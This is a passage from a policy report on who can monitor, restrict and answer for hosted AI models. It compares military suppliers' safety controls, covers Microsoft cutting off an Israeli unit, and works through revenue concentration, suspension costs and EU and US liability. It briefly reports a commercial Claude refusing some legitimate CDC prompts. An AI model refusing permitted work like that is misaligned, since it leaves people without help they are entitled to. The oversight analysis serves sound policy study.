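| Who controls the safety filters | Nobody, as the monitor can't block | OpenAI | Google, but it must adjust them on request |
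| Who monitors use | Not Anthropic | OpenAI, with classifiers and cleared staff | Not disclosed |
| Who can refuse a use | Anthropic on paper, though it could not see or stop one | OpenAI, through its safeguards or by ending the contract after a breach | Google has no veto over lawful operations |

If OpenAI's account is right, it has more practical power over the military's use of its models than Anthropic had, because it can update a classifier while the department is using the service and Anthropic could not. Yet the department called Anthropic a threat because the company might alter its models, and accepted OpenAI on the same day. The most likely explanation is that the department cared more about the lawful-use term than about the technology. The Washington majority came close to this conclusion when it found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that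 the Department deemed essential".

### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

Suppliers sometimes withdraw services from part of a military customer. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

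Microsoft said in May that its first review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The second review did not read the unit's files either, because Microsoft's privacy commitments ruled that out. Reviewers worked from Microsoft's business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. These supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

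Records of this kind can show how much storage a customer rents, where it is and which AI tools the customer pays for, but not what the files contain. A vast archive of intercepted calls could produce much the same bill as one of television programmes, and the records would distinguish them only if someone had described the project in an email. Microsoft therefore needed outsiders to tell it what to look for. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

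Microsoft cut off the service seven weeks after the story appeared. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication, so the unit had partly finished with the service by then. The unit still lost a supplier, and the decision showed that a company can enforce its terms against a military customer without reading the customer's data. But Microsoft could act only because it ran the servers. On a classified network like the one that held Claude Gov, Anthropic would have had no storage account to disable.

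### Contracts, refusals and cleared staff

Contract terms have some effect even when the supplier can't check whether they are followed. Officials who plan to break one may have to overcome objections from their own lawyers, and an employee who objects can cite the contract. The department spent months trying to remove two clauses that Anthropic could not enforce, so it evidently thought they mattered. But a supplier can act only on breaches it learns about, and a secret operation may not become public for years. Ending the contract would not have let Anthropic shut down a copy of Claude Gov that was already running.

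A trained refusal goes wherever the model goes, including onto a network the developer can't see. But it may not trigger if an analyst asks the model to match a list of phone numbers with a list of addresses without mentioning that the people are Americans. Refusals also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this.

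The department tests each new model before deploying it, so it can reject one that refuses too much. The Washington ruling gives it further leverage, because the majority treated the training of new versions as a way for a supplier to manipulate its product. A developer that trains its next model to refuse a military task may now risk having that training treated as manipulation, as well as losing the sale.

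Cleared staff can learn what a request is for more easily than a model can, because they may know which operation it belongs to and they can ask. OpenAI hasn't published how many cleared staff it has, which prompts they may read or whether they can stop a use themselves. These staff also depend on the government for their clearances, and they could not freely tell uncleared executives what they had seen. An engineer who questioned an operation would be doing roughly what the Anthropic executive did over Venezuela.

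OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than the others because it tries to let the company keep seeing the traffic, and none of these measures replaces that. Its classifiers can monitor every request, and its cleared staff can investigate the doubtful ones. If OpenAI refused a task, the department could still take it to a supplier with fewer controls. The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor is a priority, and Google has already agreed to adjust its filters on request.

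## Can a developer afford to cut off its largest customers?

The Defense Department could replace Claude because other developers wanted the work. Large businesses also have a choice of suppliers, and a developer that suspends a large customer starts losing money the same day. The best figures on how much it would lose come from Anthropic, which had to describe its finances in a prospectus when it applied on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has filed a prospectus confidentially, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, thinks a public version is likely in 2027.

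On these figures, Anthropic could survive losing any one customer. Giving up a cloud company such as Amazon would be much harder, because Amazon sells Claude, supplies the computers that run it and owns part of Anthropic.

### How much comes from a few customers

In 2025 Anthropic relied heavily on two customers. They supplied about $1.2 billion of its annualised revenue when the total was about $4 billion, according to a report by The Information described in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Some investors guessed that the two were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but nobody confirmed this. Over the whole of 2025, two unnamed customers each brought in 12% of revenue, or about $550 million, according to a confidential draft of the prospectus obtained by Reuters and summarised in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙).

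*Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, reports that no customer exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026 and that the five largest together accounted for about 25%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies roughly 29% in the first half of the year if the same five companies led throughout.

Anthropic's largest customers pay it more than they used to, even though they account for smaller shares of its revenue. Its revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter, so an average top-five customer was paying it about $240 million a month. The two big customers of 2025 had each paid about $46 million a month.

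Anthropic also has many more large customers than it did at the start of the year. In February, 500 businesses were spending at a rate of more than $1 million a year, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that by October the number was nearly 2,000, including 250 that were paying at least $10 million. About 40 million customers who each spend less than $100,000 a year supply roughly a quarter of revenue.

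Many of these customers may still be paying for the same kind of work. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put annual recurring revenue from Anthropic's Claude Code at $2.5 billion, and warned that Anthropic would suffer if business spending on coding levelled off or spread across specialised tools. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so that figure, from early in the year, is a poor guide to coding's current share. Claude Code makes Anthropic less dependent on operators like Cursor, because programmers can buy it directly.

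OpenAI has published much less. It built its business on ChatGPT subscriptions, and no single subscriber matters to it financially. But its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors in August that the company now earns more from businesses than from consumers, so it may be moving towards Anthropic's position.

### Sales through the clouds

Sales through Amazon and Google made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙. In the first half of 2026, nearly 50% came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The newer figure also includes Microsoft, so the rise may have almost stopped.

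Reuters calculated that in 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Anthropic sales they brought in, a total of $351 million. Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue and the fee as a cost, and OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue. The dispute matters little here, because subtracting the fees would lower the two clouds' share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue only from 47% to about 43%.

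These shares combine Bedrock with services that send Anthropic the prompts, such as Claude in Foundry. They therefore give only an upper limit on the revenue from traffic hosted by another company, and they don't mean that Anthropic cannot see half of its traffic.

The clouds also collect customers' payments. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, 60% of which Amazon and Google were due to collect. A dispute with Amazon could therefore delay payments from thousands of customers who had no part in it. According to 龙, the draft prospectus also warned that the clouds can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, which could influence how much computing power they give Anthropic and how hard they promote Claude.

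### Investor, supplier, reseller and rival

| Cloud company | Investment in Anthropic | Computing Anthropic has agreed to buy | Rival models it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8 billion before April 2026, then up to $25 billion more | $110 billion | Its own and OpenAI's |
| Google | Yes | At least $121.3 billion | Its own and OpenAI's |
| Microsoft | Yes | $31.4 billion | OpenAI's |

*'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives the figures for Amazon's and Microsoft's computing, taken from the draft that Reuters saw. Google's figure comes from the amended prospectus of 2 November. Each of these companies can also be a customer. Microsoft, for example, offers Claude inside GitHub Copilot and its office assistant.

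In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic at once and up to $20 billion more if certain milestones were met, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Across all its suppliers, Anthropic must pay for most of the computing it has ordered, even if it doesn't use it. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," according to the draft prospectus.

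Suppose AWS were slow to act against Bedrock customers who broke Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic could complain, keep its next model off Bedrock or withdraw Claude entirely. Withdrawing would cost Anthropic a large part of its sales, and it would still owe Amazon for computing, so it would almost certainly negotiate. AWS would lose its fee on any customer it suspended. Neither company therefore has a financial reason to press for strict enforcement.

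Amazon couldn't treat Anthropic carelessly either, because driving Claude's customers away would damage its own investment. In one quarter of the first half of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from its stake in Anthropic than from its entire advertising business (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

Amazon's power over Anthropic comes mainly from these contracts, because its shares give it little say. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's strategic partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares. After the share sale, a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can generally elect most of the board. An investor who disliked a costly suspension therefore could not simply vote the directors out.

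All three clouds sell both Claude and OpenAI's models, so none has an exclusive right to resell either. Microsoft, however, has special claims on OpenAI's revenue and models. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 market watchers put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at a fifth. On those terms, Microsoft would lose money when OpenAI suspended a paying customer, even one that had never used Azure. Under an agreement the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. A reseller with such rights is in a stronger position than an ordinary customer because the developer can't simply take the models back.

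### What a suspension costs

An invented example shows why a developer might treat a large operator more gently than a small one. Suppose the developer earns $10 billion a year, 15% of it ($1.5 billion) from one operator with a million users who all use the model equally. A small operator has 100 users and pays $10,000. Each operator has one user trying to build malware, and the developer is considering a response that would last a month.

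| Response | Revenue lost | Honest users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the small operator | $833 | 99 |
| Suspend the large operator | $125 million | 999,999 |
| Switch off one feature, used by 2% of the large operator's users | $2.5 million | 19,999 |
| Block a group of 100 of its users that includes the attacker | $12,500 | 99 |
| Block only the attacker | $125 | 0 |

If the developer expects the malware to cost it $1 million in legal bills and damage to its reputation, it will suspend the small operator but not the large one, even though the malware would be equally harmful in either case. Harm to the victims affects this decision only if the developer has to pay for it or chooses to consider it.

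Even a developer that didn't care about money should think hard before cutting off nearly a million people because of one stranger. Some of those people may be nurses or accountants in the middle of a job.

Applying the same simple rule to every operator wouldn't be fair either. Suppose one user in 10,000 is seriously abusive. An operator with a million users would have about 100 abusers, while one with 100 users would have about a 1% chance of having any. If the developer suspended every operator with a single abusive user, it would lose all its large customers and keep nearly all its small ones. If it judged operators by their rate of abuse instead, it would treat the large operator's 100 abusers as normal.

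If the operator labels its users honestly, the developer can block only the attacker and lose $125, as the last row of the table shows, so it no longer has to choose between safety and a big contract. On Bedrock, the developer would depend on AWS and the operator to do this.

Without labels, the developer will probably start with a milder step. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* says Anthropic can warn a customer, slow its traffic or limit its access before suspending or ending that access. A phone call and a deadline will often be the right response to a company that wants to fix the problem. The risk is that the developer keeps extending the deadline for a large customer but closes a small customer's account with an automated email.

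Customers can also negotiate exemptions before anything goes wrong. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic's policy lets it agree to different use restrictions with governments. Anthropic's decision to revise the 30-day retention rule for Fable within twelve weeks suggests that large businesses have influence too.

### Fixed bills and spare capacity

Anthropic has no customer as large relative to its size as the one in the example, but the sums are bigger because Anthropic is a bigger company. Suspending an average top-five customer for a month would have cost it about $240 million in the third quarter, when it made an operating loss of $567 million.

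A developer that cut off its largest customers would still have to pay its bills. By the time of its amended prospectus, Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to computing and other purchases. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, which is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Customers had committed far less in return, and Anthropic's contracted revenue not yet earned was only $13.8 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

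But a suspension would also free computing power, which Anthropic has recently been short of. When demand exceeds the capacity it has ordered in advance, Anthropic buys more at short notice and at a higher price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Sacra puts the cost of this extra capacity at $5 billion in the third quarter. With one fewer large customer, Anthropic could have bought less of it or served other customers better. The same suspension would cost much more in a year when Anthropic's computers were idle.

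The customer might also leave for good. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI has since cut its prices, and software engineers have been using its models more, Forlini reports. A coding tool that already offers several developers' models can move its users to another one in an afternoon, so the threat of suspension does little to make its operator careful.

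Other customers would find it harder to leave. PitchBook argued that businesses had built Claude Code so deeply into their software and compliance systems that even a better rival model would not easily replace it. The figures so far support this. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But that figure comes from a period when almost everyone was buying more AI, and it can't show what a customer would do after a suspension.

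### Windsurf

In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the direct Claude capacity it sold to Windsurf, a well-known coding tool, with only a few days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's users could still reach Claude with their own API keys.

Anthropic's motive was commercial, so the case is weak evidence of how it would respond to misuse. It does show that a popular product did not protect an operator once Anthropic had a strong reason to act. Honest operators are exposed too, since Windsurf had to find other capacity within days. An operator that remembers this will probably sign up a second developer, which makes it safer but also harder to discipline.

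Anthropic's willingness to end the telecommunications company's access to Mythos is a closer test because the customer was a global business. But American officials made the request, and no public account suggests that the company had misused the model. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking the rules, but FoloToy was a small customer.

### Customers who broke the rules

In its prospectus, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its $33.242 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The estimate covers what Anthropic earned from these customers before it limited or ended their access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Together, they brought in at least as much as an average top-five customer, which supplied about 5%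 of revenue.

Anthropic has acted against accounts worth a great deal of money. It expanded its systems for finding and restricting them in August and September, and warned that the effort could slow its growth. This was just before it asked the public to invest, when a company that cared only about its share price might have waited.

The figure is weaker evidence about large customers. Fried reports that some outside experts believe much of this revenue came from distillation. A lab that distils Claude is training a competitor, so Anthropic has commercial and safety reasons to stop it. Anthropic can also close the labs' many accounts one at a time, without having to confront a major client.

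The prospectus doesn't name the customers, so readers can't tell whether any of the largest were among them. It also counts only customers Anthropic had identified, so it could easily miss some on Bedrock. Anthropic said the estimate might change as its monitoring improved.

Anthropic also records revenue as it serves each request, so it earns money from a customer who breaks its rules until it notices the violation. A developer can therefore lose revenue by investing in better monitoring, even if it never deliberately overlooks a violation. Anthropic calls the delay in detecting violations common across the industry, which is probably true.

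Public reports are weak evidence of whether large customers get special treatment. If Anthropic discovered that someone at a bank was misusing Claude, it would probably call the bank's security team, and neither side would have a reason to announce it. A lack of public reports could equally mean that a developer fixes its large customers' problems by phone or that it ignores them.

### Reasons to enforce the rules anyway

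Developers sometimes turn down money. Anthropic gave up sales when it barred companies owned mainly by Chinese businesses, and it lost the Defense Department's business by keeping its two limits on military use. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes towards the company could reduce revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company's leaders made these decisions after long discussion and could defend them in public, so the decisions don't prove that a manager would suspend a valued client over an alarming pattern in recent traffic.

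Anthropic's legal form gives that manager some support. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives the directors room to accept a loss but sets no rule for when they should.

Large customers also have their own reasons to prevent misuse. Anthropic's earlier terms for Claude on Google Cloud required customers to make reasonable efforts to keep their users within the rules and to cooperate with reasonable requests for information (Anthropic, 2024). A large company has lawyers who read such clauses and security staff who can act on them.

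Claude is also a small expense for most of these companies. Half of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue) pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter this spending was less than 0.1% of those customers' total costs. A bank would lose far more from a data theft by one of its programmers than it spends on the model, so a warning from Anthropic will usually be enough to make the bank act.

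An operator like Cursor has weaker reasons than a bank to stop misuse, because its users are strangers who pay it and the victims are probably strangers too. Two customers that each bring in 4% of revenue may therefore need very different treatment. The developer can rely on the bank to deal with its own staff, but with the operator it needs labels for individual users and a credible threat of suspension.

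Anthropic can probably make that threat more credibly now than later. Its revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. At that pace, Anthropic would make up for losing an average top-five customer in about ten days. It would still lose the sales unless it could sell the freed capacity to someone else, but investors might hardly notice. Anthropic expects its growth to slow. At 5% a quarter, the same loss would take nearly three months to make up, and most of the computing bills would still be due.

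## Who is legally responsible along the chain?

A developer has a stronger reason to stop misuse through another company's product if the law can make it pay for the harm. European and American law differ on when a developer must pay, but both fit the developer and the operator better than the cloud platform between them.

### Roles in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for models and AI systems. A model becomes a system when somebody adds the parts people need to use it, such as a chat window. In the hospital example, Anthropic is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software firm that builds and sells the chatbot is the provider of a system, and the hospital that uses it in its work is the deployer. The patient has no duties because the definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

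Under the EU's AI Act, a developer remains the model's provider when it sells through another company. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a first release through an API, a cloud service or a mobile app as placing a model on the market. Anthropic therefore has to document Claude and assess its risks even where AWS runs the servers. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

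AWS's legal role is less clear. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a distributor as a company in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes an AI system available. The definition doesn't mention models, so AWS seems to fall outside it when it sells Claude in Bedrock as a bare model. If AWS sold a finished assistant under its own name, it would be a provider. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says that real chains are often "far more complex and dynamic" than the roles the Act sets out.

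A developer can also supply a model outside the EU and clearly rule out its use in the EU. An operator that then builds the model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider. An app maker that reached such a model through a relay could owe regulators technical documents that only the developer has.

### When a customer becomes a provider

A firm that adapts a model rarely takes over the developer's duties. Under the Commission's test, it does so only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the firm would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵, so a fine-tuning run of 10²¹ would be 20,000 times too small. If the firm can't learn or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced ones, and a third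 of 10²³ for the rest.

If a modification exceeds the threshold, the firm mostly has to document its own changes, but if the original model has systemic risk, the firm also takes on the safety duties. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold. Hosting complicates this because a customer that fine-tunes Claude through an API never holds the weights, and the Commission says control of the weights may be important in deciding whether the customer or the developer made the change.

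A business can become the provider of a high-risk system much more easily. This category covers sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, and AI in some regulated products. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a business takes over a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, a hospital that bought a general chatbot and used it to sort emergency patients by urgency would become a provider.

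The chatbot's original provider would then have to give the hospital technical documentation, describe known failures and allow targeted access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the provider's terms could therefore leave the hospital to meet all the duties without this help.

The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Most apps will never fall under them. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. A chatbot must still tell people that they are talking to a machine.

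### Information passed down the chain

Model providers must already give businesses that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* requires this information to include the provider's usage policy. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

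The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or service for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This duty seems to cover AWS, whatever its role under the other definitions, because AWS supplies a service.

A software firm that receives too little information from a developer can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission handles complaints confidentially but doesn't accept anonymous ones, so a small firm might hesitate to complain about the only supplier of the model it depends on.

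These duties do much more to help the software firm learn about Claude than to help Anthropic learn what the firm's users are doing with it.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents. According to the European Commission, most of these providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to do this. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

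The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits developers to monitor their models after release. A developer must monitor its model in any of its own products that use it. For products made by others, the chapter gives examples of what the developer can do, such as collecting users' feedback, watching public forums and known malware, or analysing logs in ways that preserve privacy. Anthropic could therefore follow the chapter without obtaining any prompts from Bedrock.

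Developers must report incidents in which their model was directly or indirectly involved, within these limits:

| What happened | Time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. If AWS or an operator found out in March that Claude had helped in an attack and told Anthropic in May, Anthropic could still report on time. The code requires developers to make reporting easier for businesses that use their models by telling them about any direct reporting channels. It doesn't require developers to include a clause in their contracts with cloud platforms that obliges the platforms to report incidents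 to them, which would have been a simple addition.

The reports may also lack detail. Developers should include the inputs that led to the harm, but only to the best of their knowledge, and on Bedrock they ordinarily don't have those inputs. The code similarly asks developers to describe how their models fit into other products "insofar as the Signatory is aware".

### European powers since August 2026

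On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and require a developer to fix problems, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In serious cases, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

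Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that these powers apply to model providers, not to deployers of high-risk systems. If the Commission wanted Claude withdrawn, it would address Anthropic, which would then have to ask AWS to remove the model from Bedrock. The June shutdown suggests that this could happen within hours.

Who supervises a finished product depends on who made it. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose maker also developed the model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most others, including the hospital's chatbot. A national authority that can't get the model information it needs to investigate a high-risk system can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The Act has no comparable procedure for getting prompts held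 by a cloud platform.

One newer rule takes more account of who controls a hosted service. From 2 December 2026, a European Union ban covers AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a provider can break this ban without intending this output, if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. If the provider keeps effective control of the system, for instance through a web interface, the safeguards could include following up on misuse. A similar principle for other serious harms would suit hosted models well, because it puts more responsibility on the company that can see and stop the misuse.

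European regulators can also take action against the service that distributes a model's output. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. X and Grok's developer, xAI, belong to the same group, so the case will do little to clarify how to divide responsibility between separate companies.

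### The legal basis of the June order

The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first to apply American export law to a hosted model. Herrera and Nolan report that the commerce secretary's letter relied on the concept of a "deemed export" to cover foreign nationals inside the United States. The export regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents don't count as foreigners for this purpose.

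The rule makes sense in a laboratory, where a visiting engineer who sees an American chip company's secret designs can take the knowledge home. But someone who uses Fable through an API receives answers and never sees the weights or source code. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Fortune that the government was relying on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. He thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The letter might also conflict with the First Amendment, since American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

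The government could make a better argument that some of Fable's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as working code for an advanced cyberattack. But that would justify blocking those answers more than withholding the whole model from a foreign accountant. Congress has also been considering extending export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to do this, which suggests that many of its members doubted existing law was enough. The department has since lifted the June controls, which left the argument unsettled.

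If the order was lawful, its consequences extend well beyond Anthropic's own customers. Greenberg Traurig warns that a deemed export could occur when a foreign employee or contractor uses a restricted model indirectly, through an internal tool, an automated agent or a program that routes requests. A company might not know that its software calls the model, so the firm advises businesses to check model names, aliases and fallback settings, and to ask whether a supplier is still sending traffic to a suspended model through a managed service or secondary platform. It also advises them to keep records of when they cut off access.

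The letter was addressed to Anthropic, but export law also punishes anyone who knowingly helps break it. AWS would have taken a serious risk by continuing to serve Fable after Anthropic asked it to stop. An operator that had forgotten to close a connection would have had a better defence, at least until somebody told it about the connection.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

An export rule based on nationality would be easier to follow if cloud platforms had to verify their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring this of American providers of computing infrastructure and foreign companies that resell their services. They would identify foreign customers by collecting details such as names, addresses, payment methods and IP addresses. The proposal would also require reports on foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used for malicious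 cyber activity. The department had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025.

Even if the rule had taken effect, it might not have covered much of the traffic to hosted models. It concerned customers who rent computing power to run software of their choice, but a Bedrock customer may only send prompts to a model that AWS already runs. The rule would also have required identifying the software firm in the hospital example, but not the patients.

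These rules also fit distillation poorly. A lab that collects a model's answers through a reseller doesn't need to rent computers from the cloud platform and never receives the weights. So far, developers have relied mainly on their own terms and on closing accounts to counter it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a report that includes any general restrictions on the model's use. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

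New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law puts duties on a company simply because it resells a model or builds a product on one. Amazon and Google can be covered as developers of their own models. The laws also focus on disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

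Operators face more direct rules if they offer companion chatbots. California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, applies to whoever makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state, even if another company developed the model. The operator must have a procedure for dealing with users who talk about suicide and must take extra precautions with children. Users injured by a violation can sue. A hospital chatbot that only answers medical questions probably isn't a companion chatbot, so the law would not help the hospital's patients.

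### A wrong answer about a tablet

Suppose the hospital's chatbot tells the patient that she can stop taking her blood-pressure tablet. No nurse checks the answer, although Anthropic's policy requires it. She stops, and two weeks later she has a stroke.

If this happened in Europe, regulators could use the AI Act to ask Anthropic, for example, whether it had told the software firm about Claude's weaknesses in medicine, but the Act would not compensate her. If the chatbot's advice made it a medical device that needed outside approval, then from August 2028 the firm would also have to meet the Act's high-risk rules. In either case, AWS would have few duties beyond those in its agreement with the firm.

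Compensation depends on other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant would have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused her stroke, but not that the maker was careless. The software firm would be the obvious defendant as the product's manufacturer. Anthropic could also be liable as a component maker if Claude itself was defective, but it would argue that the firm had left out the review that made the product safe. Courts would have to decide whether a wrong answer is a defect in the software or just bad information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product.

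In the United States, the patient would rely mainly on state law. Her strongest claim would probably be against the hospital, which owed her proper care and skipped the nurse's review. She could also sue the firm for designing a chatbot that sent medical advice without waiting for approval. A California law in force since January 2026 would bar all the companies from arguing in their defense that the AI had caused the harm autonomously.

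A claim against Anthropic would be harder, but *Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows how one might work. A mother sued Google and the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her to pursue Google as a component supplier, because she alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its model into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide. Anthropic's part in the hospital's chatbot looks much smaller than the one Google allegedly played, because Anthropic sold a standard model through AWS and may never have spoken to the software firm.

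| Rules | Whom they reach in this case | Where the position is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model rules | Anthropic | AWS, as host of another company's model |
| AI Act, high-risk rules, from August 2028 | The firm and the hospital, if the chatbot qualifies | How much help AWS and Anthropic must agree to give |
| EU product liability | The firm, and Anthropic if Claude was defective | AWS, and whether a wrong answer counts as a defect |
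| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody, because the harm is too small | None |
| American injury claims | The hospital and the firm | Anthropic and AWS |
| An export order like June's, if it covered the model | Anthropic, and anyone who knowingly helped it break the order | The firm and the hospital, if they didn't know the patient's nationality |

AWS is the party most likely to avoid liability, although it ran the model and was the only company besides the firm that processed the full prompt. This is partly reasonable, because AWS didn't design the chatbot and couldn't have known whether a nurse was reading the answers. The case for holding AWS responsible would be much stronger if it had ignored repeated warnings about the firm, or if a fault in its own filters had changed the answer.

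The contracts between these companies may also change who pays after a judgment, since a supplier can require its customer to cover any damages. A small software firm could go bankrupt because it made that promise to a much larger supplier. The patient signed none of these contracts, so they don't determine whom she can sue.

She would also have to prove what the chatbot told her. Anthropic never received the conversation, and AWS ordinarily keeps no copy when the model is Claude Opus 4.8. Unless she took a screenshot, her case may depend on logs held by the firm or the hospital, the two parties with the most to lose from them. A European court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and, if the defendant refuses, presume that the product was defective. These powers help less against a firm that has lawfully kept no logs.

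## Which remedies would close which gaps?

AWS never shows Anthropic the hospital's prompts, but it knows things about the software firm that Anthropic may not, such as who pays its bill and how old its account is. AWS can also refuse to serve the firm. Governments already use companies in this position as checkpoints. Airlines must check passengers' identities and turn some people away, and banks must report suspicious payments.

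*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used these comparisons to argue for similar duties on companies that rent out computing power. They would protect AI models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers tell regulators and cut off customers who break the rules. They could do much of this without reading customers' data, because their billing records already show how much computing each customer uses. Technical data from the machines can also suggest whether a customer is training a model or running one.

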